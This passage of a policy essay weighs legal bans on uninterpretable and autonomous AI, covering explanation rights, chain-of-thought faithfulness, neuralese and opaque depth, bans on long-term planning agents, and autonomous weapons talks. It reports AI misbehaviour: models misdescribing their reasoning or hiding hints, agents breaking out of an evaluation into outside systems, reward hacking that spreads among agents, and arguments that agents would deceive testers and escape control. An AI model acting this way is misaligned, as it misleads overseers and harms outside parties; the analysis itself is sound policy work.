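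A broad rule would have to apply before anyone had done those comparisons. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* that requiring every high-risk system to be interpretable would ban random forests and neural networks, and so most of the best-performing machine learning. Grady compares a single decision tree with a random forest, which combines the results of perhaps thousands of trees. The forest usually predicts better, but examining any one tree no longer reveals how the system reached its output.

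Grady would require interpretability only where it matters more than safety or accuracy, as with bank loans, and would accept explanations elsewhere. But Grady concedes that different methods can explain the same system differently, and that the provider chooses the method. This is a serious weakness when the provider and the person affected are in dispute. The EU avoided the ban in its final Act, which requires that people using a high-risk system can interpret its output, but not that they can follow the model itself.

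### Legal rights to an explanation

Courts and regulators already have some experience of enforcing explanations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's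 interest in secrecy against the customer's right to information.

This standard permits opaque models, because a company can find out how different data would change a result by running the model again with new inputs. But the explanation has to describe what the company actually did, so a plausible story made up afterwards should fail.

American credit law is closer to a ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that this applies even when the lender's algorithm is too complicated to yield those reasons, which means a lender may not use a model it cannot explain. The bureau also noted that some lenders rely on post hoc explanation methods, and that they must be able to check the accuracy of these explanations, which may be impossible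 for the least interpretable models. The regulations don't require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a short notice can comply.

Rane's argument about decisions by the American government starts from due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will not take away a person's liberty or property without fair procedure, including notice of the reasons and a chance to contest them. Rane argues that AI in its current form cannot provide this and should not make decisions to which due process applies. A logistic regression with a plain-English ranking of its factors might be acceptable, as might a random forest with limited tree depth, but Rane would not let a large language model decide who keeps disability benefits.

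Rane's main case, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), also shows a limit of banning opaque models. Idaho's health department used a statistical tool to cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. Its designers had discarded more than half of the available records and built the model on 733 data points. The department itself estimated that the tool would give 15% of people too little money. The court rejected the department's claim that the tool was a trade secret and found that the notices left people unable to work out why their budgets had shrunk. Yet the tool ran in a spreadsheet, and its arithmetic may well have been simple enough to meet a strict definition of interpretable. The department caused the harm by keeping the tool secret and never checking it, which a disclosure rule would have addressed better than a ban.

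Rane accepts that disclosure could have fixed the older scoring tools, but not large neural networks, which stay opaque even to their creators.

### How much researchers can trace

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic made one of the most detailed attempts to explain a language model's outputs by its internal calculations. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to imitate its calculations using millions of "features" that people could interpret, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as a place or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features influenced which others on the way to the output, then tested the diagram by suppressing features in the original model. For example, when Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a feature for the planned rhyme word was active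 before the second line began, and suppressing it changed how the line ended.

The researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts. Even then, the diagram captured only a fraction of the calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse. These figures are from early 2025, and automation has probably made the work faster. But an agent may produce many thousands of words in one task, and in December 2026 *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) still called the tools for understanding a model's internal reasoning "limited". No frontier model could pass a test that required a complete map of its calculations.

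In the same work, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. One set of features inside the model estimated the total, another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. An inspector who relied on that explanation would have been misled about how the model reached its answer.

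### How often written reasoning leaves out the cause

A model's chain of thought should be better evidence of its reasoning than its answer to a question asked afterwards, because the model uses the chain of thought while working. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to a scratchpad. A model can do only so much calculation before it has to produce a token, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. Developers can read these notes too, and OpenAI has caught models misbehaving in training this way.

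The text is useful to a monitor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses this with three letters: *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written text:

P → C → A

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer through a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning. An inspector could in principle test whether the reasoning is sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (it contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer) and necessary (changing it changes the answer). The necessity test matters because a model could pass the sufficiency test by writing a persuasive justification for an answer it had already reached.

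Researchers often test for shortcuts by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

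*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' private reasoning with the answers users see. It covers 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. In 55.4% of those cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In some of these cases, the model may have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Even so, if a law gave people only the visible explanation, they would often not learn of a cause that the developer could find in its own logs.

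These experiments may exaggerate the problem for monitoring. A model can follow a hint to option B without writing out any steps, but it needs written steps for work too complicated to do in one go. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through to the answer. It finds that the role of the written reasoning depends on the difficulty of the task, and on easy problems the text may have little effect on the answer. Planning to sabotage a company's computers would usually be hard, so the chain of thought is more likely to reveal the plan. But *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful and were still hard to monitor, because their reasoning left out important factors.

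Developers may be able to train models to write reasoning that better reflects how they reach their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer altered versions of the question. If this works well on frontier models, a legal standard for written reasoning would become more realistic. At the moment, an inspector would find that the same model meets such a standard on some tasks and fails it on others.

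### Proposals to keep reasoning readable

Some researchers and companies want to forbid designs that would eliminate a frontier model's readable chain of thought, because it is one of the few ways to see how the model reasons. They worry about "neuralese", in which a model reasons, or agents communicate, by passing strings of numbers instead of words. Companies have a commercial reason to drop text, since it discards a lot of information. Scribner reports a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times as fast as text-based agents and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

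The subject became urgent on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that less of Astra's reasoning would be visible. OpenAI was reportedly using "recurrent depth", which runs the same layers of the network several times before producing each token. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As Hashim notes, Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, but a model with so little extra depth would still have to write down much of its reasoning. According to Lü Qian of the Chinese outlet Yicai (2026), Pachocki conceded that monitoring was fragile and getting harder, denied that changes in architecture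 were the reason, and wanted to avoid a race towards models nobody can monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it would take a law to stop such a race.

The dispute produced a quantity that a law could use. Opaque serial depth is, roughly, the longest chain of calculations a model can perform one after another without any of it passing through readable text. In simplified form:

opaque depth ≈ layers × passes through the layers between readable tokens

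A conventional model with 100 layers has an opaque depth of about 100, however long its chain of thought, because each step in that chain goes through a written token. If the developer runs every layer twice, the depth is about 200. If the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself for 1,000 steps before writing anything, the depth is about 100,000. A statute could set a limit between these values, and a developer could calculate before training whether a design complied.

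Redwood Research has so far asked for disclosure of opaque depth instead of a limit on it. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report the opaque depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. If necessary, they could do so without seeing the company's designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also run stress tests in which they train a model to do something harmful without revealing it in its chain of thought. Redwood acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure, because agents that share parts of their internal memory could communicate secretly while adding very little depth.

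Supporters of a ban disagree about whether it should cover a design or a result. One participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests a rule about results. A company could use a model internally only if the model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after training to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice. A company whose model evaded the monitor could improve its monitoring and try again, and nobody would have to decide in advance whether neuralese is dangerous.

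Another participant replies that the test would come too late, after the company had spent a fortune on the model and had every reason to argue about the method. Retraining would be extremely expensive. The tests also cover only the kinds of sabotage that people have thought of. A rule against certain architectures would apply before training and could have a precise mathematical definition. The participant seems right about the incentives, which would be much the same for any licence that a company applies for after building the product. But larger models can do more reasoning in a single step without any change in design, so under an architecture rule the written text could gradually become less informative while every model stayed legal.

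Some would also forbid developers from penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. An inspector could look for such penalties in training records, but the boundary is unclear because a developer that rewards short answers or a polite tone may unintentionally put similar pressure on the reasoning.

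In December 2026 Microsoft became the largest company to support restricting systems nobody can interpret. Its draft code of conduct forbids its own models to reason or communicate in neuralese. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that the company also wants monitorability to be a condition for giving AI agents more autonomy in research. According to *Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Using a Language Humans Can't Understand* (International Business Times UK, 2026), Microsoft is urging lawmakers to restrict systems that reason and communicate in numerical form without meaningful human oversight. Taken literally, that would cover every neural network, since they all calculate in numbers, so the wording of any law would matter a great deal. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is more cautious about legal limits in general, and calls for an "evidence-based conversation"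 about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

*Linguistic Imperialism in AI* argues that no such ban can work, because a model could hide a step in a code or in the placement of punctuation marks. This is a good reason not to trust the text completely, but a weaker objection to limiting depth, which restricts how much a model can work out without writing anything. Baronchelli raises the subtler difficulty that groups of agents can give English words their own meanings, so an inspector could read every message without understanding it. In experiments with groups of ten agents, the agents used ordinary colour words for objects that had no colour. Two agents in the same group chose the same word for an object 63% of the time, against 16% for agents from different groups.

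### Too strict or too loose

A statute that required people to be able to follow a model by hand, or to have a complete map of its mechanism, would outlaw every frontier model. Some supporters would welcome that, but the statute would also outlaw the software hospitals use to read X-rays and most fraud detection. A legislature that wanted to stop frontier development could do so with far less damage by limiting training compute. If the statute accepted explanations instead, nearly every developer could comply at once, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of anything, and can describe doing a sum by one method when it used another.

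A minimum accuracy for explanations would help where an inspector can check them against the model's behaviour in thousands of similar cases, as with loans. It would help much less with a general-purpose agent, whose most dangerous action may be one nobody has seen before. The strict definition is therefore easiest to defend for decisions such as bail, benefits and credit, where the person affected needs reasons and a simple model is often about as accurate. For frontier models, an inspector could enforce a limit on opaque depth today. A model that complied would still be uninterpretable, but its developer would have a better chance of noticing what it was planning.

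## Banning AI that plans and acts on its own

A legislature could limit what an AI system does without a person's involvement, even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning. Some researchers want to go further and stop developers from building certain agents at all. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face object to how much control people would give up. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors argue that nobody could test the most capable agents safely.

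### Five degrees of control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. The last column of the table gives an invented customer service example.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Drafts a reply for an employee to send |
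| Router | Which branch of the program runs | Passes a complaint to refunds or to repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the order the customer seems to mean |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | Finds the order, issues a refund and writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Writes a program to search other databases for similar complaints |

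"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that people have less chance to catch a mistake at each higher level of autonomy. A simple processor that gets something wrong produces one bad reply, while a multi-step agent may base ten further actions on the error. Actions that are harmless separately can do damage in combination, and an outsider who hijacks an agent gains whatever access its owner gave it. At the first four of the five levels, developers still choose which functions exist, so they can set limits such as blocking all contact with third parties. They lose that protection at the fifth level, where the agent writes its own code.

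Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by reading research, marketing material and news reports, then judging how autonomy affects 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They did not measure accident rates. They accept that more autonomous agents are often more useful, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking revealed the error. This incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to ban every agent that writes code.

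Mitchell and colleagues also define the top level inconsistently. In one place, they describe fully autonomous agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of levels requires only that the model create and execute new code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. A ban based on the list would outlaw most of those agents. If it used the stricter wording instead, it would spare any agent whose developer had set constraints, so its value would depend on how well those constraints held.

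### Why Cohen thinks tests would fail

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is about "long-term planning agents". Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen that year for the Center for AI Policy's podcast, gave the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which the developer supplies a numerical reward for good results and the agent learns to act in ways that increase the reward.

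Suppose managers reward such an agent every day for running a warehouse well. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. One is that good warehouse work brings reward, and the other is that reward is whatever number reaches a certain computer. An agent at least as good as people at forming hypotheses would think of the second one, and would test it if the test took little effort. It would then get more reward by controlling the computer than by running the warehouse, because managers sometimes withhold reward. To keep the number at its maximum, it would have to stop people from interfering. It could never reduce the risk of interference to zero, so it would always have a use for more power and resources.

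Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably escape human control if it could. The *Science* article extends this conclusion to long-term planning agents in general. Cohen accepts that some of them would be harmless, or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build those.

A regulator would struggle to test whether an agent would try to escape. An agent given a real opportunity may succeed, while one that recognises a fake opportunity has a strong incentive to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen adds that even years of successful tests would not show that the method is reliable, because it could work on every agent too weak to recognise the test and then fail on the first one able to. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", their abbreviation for these agents, and that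 governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. The ban would be a moratorium, since Cohen would relax it once researchers could verify that an advanced agent was safe.

Testing may still work on weaker agents, because an agent that cannot recognise a fake opportunity may reveal what it would do with a real one. The ban therefore needs a line between these agents and those able to recognise a test, and regulators cannot draw it with the tests that Cohen distrusts. Cohen suggested using training compute, while calling it crude, and was unsure whether the safe limit would be "10 to the 20 something" FLOP or "10 to the 30 something". Depending on the limit, the ban could cover models already on sale or nothing for years. Cohen expects any workable line to catch some harmless systems.

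Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since they should be no more capable than the people they imitate. In 2024 Cohen considered language models weak reinforcement learners that got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption would probably cover fewer of today's models.

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, objects in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that measuring training compute misses agents that get much of their ability from calculations they perform while planning, after training. Counting those calculations would be difficult because agents can store results, reuse them and share work with other agents. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk,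 the agent may take *T*.

One advantage is that an inspector could read that number from a log. But an action might be a single click or the launch of a program that performs a million operations, and a company could divide a long job among agents that each stay under the limit. Cohen's problem with testing also applies. If an agent is waiting for a good moment to escape, its behaviour over the first *T* − 1 actions is poor evidence of what it will do next.

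### AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the *Science* article, wants developers to build AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that forms hypotheses about the world and uses them to estimate the probability of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals. Its developers would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on how its answers affect the world, so steering events would not help it meet that objective.

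*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes using a Scientist AI to monitor agents. The system could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and other software could block the action if the chance was too high. Researchers could also use it to help design more capable AI, a job that would be especially dangerous to give to agents.

One reader of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected online that a predictor can become an agent merely because somebody labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". For example, a programmer could ask a Scientist AI which command would most likely get a file onto a certain server, run the command, report the result and ask again, creating a system that pursues a goal even if the model itself has none.

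Part of the proposal survives the objection. Deception makes Cohen's agents impossible to test, and a model without goals would have no reason to deceive its testers. But anyone with access to the model could turn it into an agent by building the loop around it, so a law that banned agents and permitted predictors would also have to restrict the software that people attach to predictors.

### Definitions that come in degrees

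*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviewed 21 works on "agentic" AI and listed the many attributes they associate with it. Even "autonomy" has more than one meaning. In a standard textbook, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning. Others call a system autonomous if it can run for long without an operator. A factory robot that repeats a programmed weld all night is autonomous only in the second sense.

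Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also use factory robots to distinguish autonomy from agency. They define agency by degree, so a system is more agentic the less anyone specifies how it should do a task, the more directly it affects the world, the more it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. They compare a search engine, whose user chooses the queries and reads the papers, with a system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review.

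*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. One of them, efficacy, combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
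| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy alone would be a poor trigger for a ban. A ban on systems at level 3 and above would outlaw AlphaGo, which can affect only a game of Go. Starting the ban at level 4 would permit Claude with its tools but take Waymo's cars off the road. A legislature could combine autonomy with efficacy, but these scores are the judgement of two researchers, and a company facing a ban would contest them. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators measure and limit agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

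### One model, five uses

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model's scores can change greatly with its tools and surroundings. Suppose a company uses one language model to handle its suppliers' bills. The table compares five ways of setting up the model under three possible bans, one of which uses an illustrative limit of 50 consecutive actions.

| How the company uses the model | Writes and runs code? | Affects the outside world without approval? | Takes over 50 actions in a row? |
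|---|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes in a bill, asks whether it is correct, and pays it | No | No | No |
| New software lets the model read the accounts and prepare payments, which an employee approves | No | No | No |
| The company lets it pay bills under $500 by itself | No | Yes | No |
| With the same permissions, it gets a month to cut supply costs by 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| It writes and tests payment software on a sealed-off copy of the accounts | Yes | No | Yes |

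The model's weights are identical in every row. A ban on agents that write and run code would outlaw only the last arrangement, which cannot spend money as long as the seal holds. It would permit the fourth, in which the model could withhold payments from suppliers for weeks before anybody noticed. Cohen's ban would cover either all five arrangements or none, because it applies to the algorithm and the resources used to train it.

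The choice of definition therefore affects whom the law should bind. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an authority could inspect them fairly easily, but these companies cannot foresee every use. If they publish the weights, anyone can add software that turns the model into an agent. A rule for products would bind whoever sells the finished agent. The *AI AGENT Act*, a June 2026 draft bill from Senator Warner's office, would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, with the power to quickly curtail products that betray consumers' trust. Such a registry suits agents sold to the public but could miss those that a company builds for itself.

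The organisation that deploys an agent usually chooses its permissions and the length of its tasks, and so decides which row of the table applies. But many organisations deploy agents, and few supervise them closely. The National Law Review cites a 2026 report by the software company Gravitee in which only 14.4% of organisations said their agents go live with full security approval. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt draws on the law governing people who act on another's behalf, and argues for new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents visible and settle who is liable for them.

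A ban on dangerous planning ability has to cover the developer, since a deployer cannot remove the ability from the model's weights, while one on excessive permissions has to cover the deployer. A statute that simply outlawed "autonomous AI" would let each argue that the other was responsible.

### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company did not intend to release the prototype that mainly drove the incident, so a licence for public release might never have applied to it.

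Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer. The vendor Enterprise DNA writes that three frontier laboratories confirmed unsanctioned actions by their agents against real targets between 16 July and 5 August.

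*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who makes much the same point as Kaplan, that the agent had cheated at the task OpenAI set rather than gone rogue. Cohen's argument does not require malice either, only that an agent discover it can score better by interfering with the test than by doing the task.

The incident supports Cohen's view that testing a capable agent can be dangerous, since a test led to a real break-in against outsiders. It gives less support to the claim that tests are uninformative, because these agents misbehaved during the evaluation, where people could detect it, and OpenAI and two outside organisations then studied what they had done. Stronger containment, or a decision to stop on 27 June, might have prevented the break-in without a ban on the agents.

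### Cheating that spreads

OpenAI's agents were communicating with one another, and groups of agents can behave very differently from one agent alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to tailor a program to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

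These results, from several of the experiments, all concern one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Seeing only teammates' honest work | 4% |
| Seeing a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| Seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Even in the first round of the team experiment, before there was any work to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced the cheating to a sentence telling the agents that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents read the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

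Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit was also much weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had not. With a fresh agent, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

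Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study with a different set-up, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Regulators should be careful about ranking models on a single experiment.

The model's weights never changed, which matters for licensing. Suppose a regulator licenses any model that cheats less than 10% of the time. If the regulator tests GPT-5.6 Luna alone, it will measure a rate of 7% and approve a model that cheats 94% of the time after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. A review may therefore be much more likely to pass a dangerous system than the regulator believes, which strengthens the case for a ban.

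Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work. This would help, but no regulator could test every combination of agents, and agents from different companies may interact after each has passed its evaluation. The licence would also have to cover how the agents work together, and the deployer would need new approval after a major change.

Some licence conditions look easy to meet and effective. In an experiment where the record showed one agent cheating but didn't label its work as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. Warnings did much less once the automatic check had accepted the cheat. In a similar experiment where it had, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests that a system should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For this kind of misbehaviour,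 a licence with such conditions seems better than a ban. The experiments are much less reassuring about an agent that hides its plans from both its teammates and the regulator.

### What a ban would cost

Companies had only just begun to market agents built on language models when Mitchell and colleagues saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. Vaid now describes teams of agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. A ban on agents that write and run code would force many organisations to dismantle systems they already use, including some that pose little danger.

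A limit on the length of autonomous work would be less burdensome, but the burden could still be large. If a research task takes an agent 2,000 actions and the law requires a person to check its work after every 50, the task would be interrupted 39 times. At five minutes each, the checks would take a little over three hours, which is bearable if the agent saves a scientist a week. But a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would need about 400 full-time reviewers.

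If regulators set the line above existing agents, Cohen's ban might block few benefits at first, and more as developers approached the line. The lost benefits could become very large, but the case for a ban is also most persuasive near the line, because a failed test could do irreversible harm. Regulators can impose conditions on agents below the line. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists several, including least privilege (access only to what the task requires), traceable identity, records that an auditor can check, and validation before deployment.

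The first bill in Congress to respond to the Hugging Face break-in takes a similar approach. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for deploying agents securely. Congressman Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the standards would help organisations keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify who built each one, monitor it and revoke its access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to adopt these safeguards, but they would be voluntary for most private companies.

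The bill would not stop a laboratory from building or testing any agent, including one like OpenAI's prototype. It might still make a later ban on some deployments easier to enforce, because an organisation has to know which agents it is running before it can switch off the banned ones.

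## Requiring a human to make the decision

A legislature can ban a use of AI agents without banning the agents themselves, by forbidding them to make certain decisions alone. If no machine may deny a patient treatment, an insurer cannot defend itself by proving that its machine is more accurate than its doctors. But the same denial is legal if a doctor makes it, so the ban's effect depends on how much the law requires the doctor to do.

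Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Roughly, a person has meaningful control over a decision if they have the information, time and skill to judge it and the authority to stop it, and if a different judgement would change the result. An employee who approves whatever appears on the screen has no meaningful control, however senior they are.

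*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and that somebody who understands it must be answerable for what it does. By this standard, a commander could control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand, without seeing the target. Diplomats have argued for years about whether that is enough.

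### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out alone. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and either a person or the weapon itself had to be able to deactivate it in time. The draft did not require a person to approve each shot, so an army could send a drone to destroy up to four tanks in a ten-kilometre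 square over two hours. The commander would exercise control mainly by setting those limits.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Their position comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which since 2012 has required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States argues that no single level suits every weapon. A system shooting down incoming drones may need less human input than a loitering munition that circles over a crowded city until it finds something to hit. That is sensible military advice, but as a legal test it lets the army decide what is appropriate, even though the rule is supposed to restrain the army.

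The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026. Its definition covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally and without intervention by its human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the experts dropped an earlier requirement that the parts be "functionally integrated". Under the earlier wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery fell outside the definition, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording could include sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review them as weapons.

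States agree less about the human role than they appear to. In a United Nations transcript from the day of adoption, Turkey stated that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the text good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

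The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed bans that would apply regardless of how much control humans had over the weapon. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed outlawing autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk killing civilians or soldiers trying to surrender. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. An inspector could check whether a weapon's programming follows a rule about targets, at least until somebody changed the software, but checking a rule about judgement requires knowing what an operator was thinking.

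In November 2026 the treaty's members met to decide whether to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented negotiations, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The experts will draft for two more years, and governments will then decide whether the result will be binding.

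Congress may make the American standard more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It made a testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Without the office's work, operators would have little basis for judging when to interrupt a weapon.

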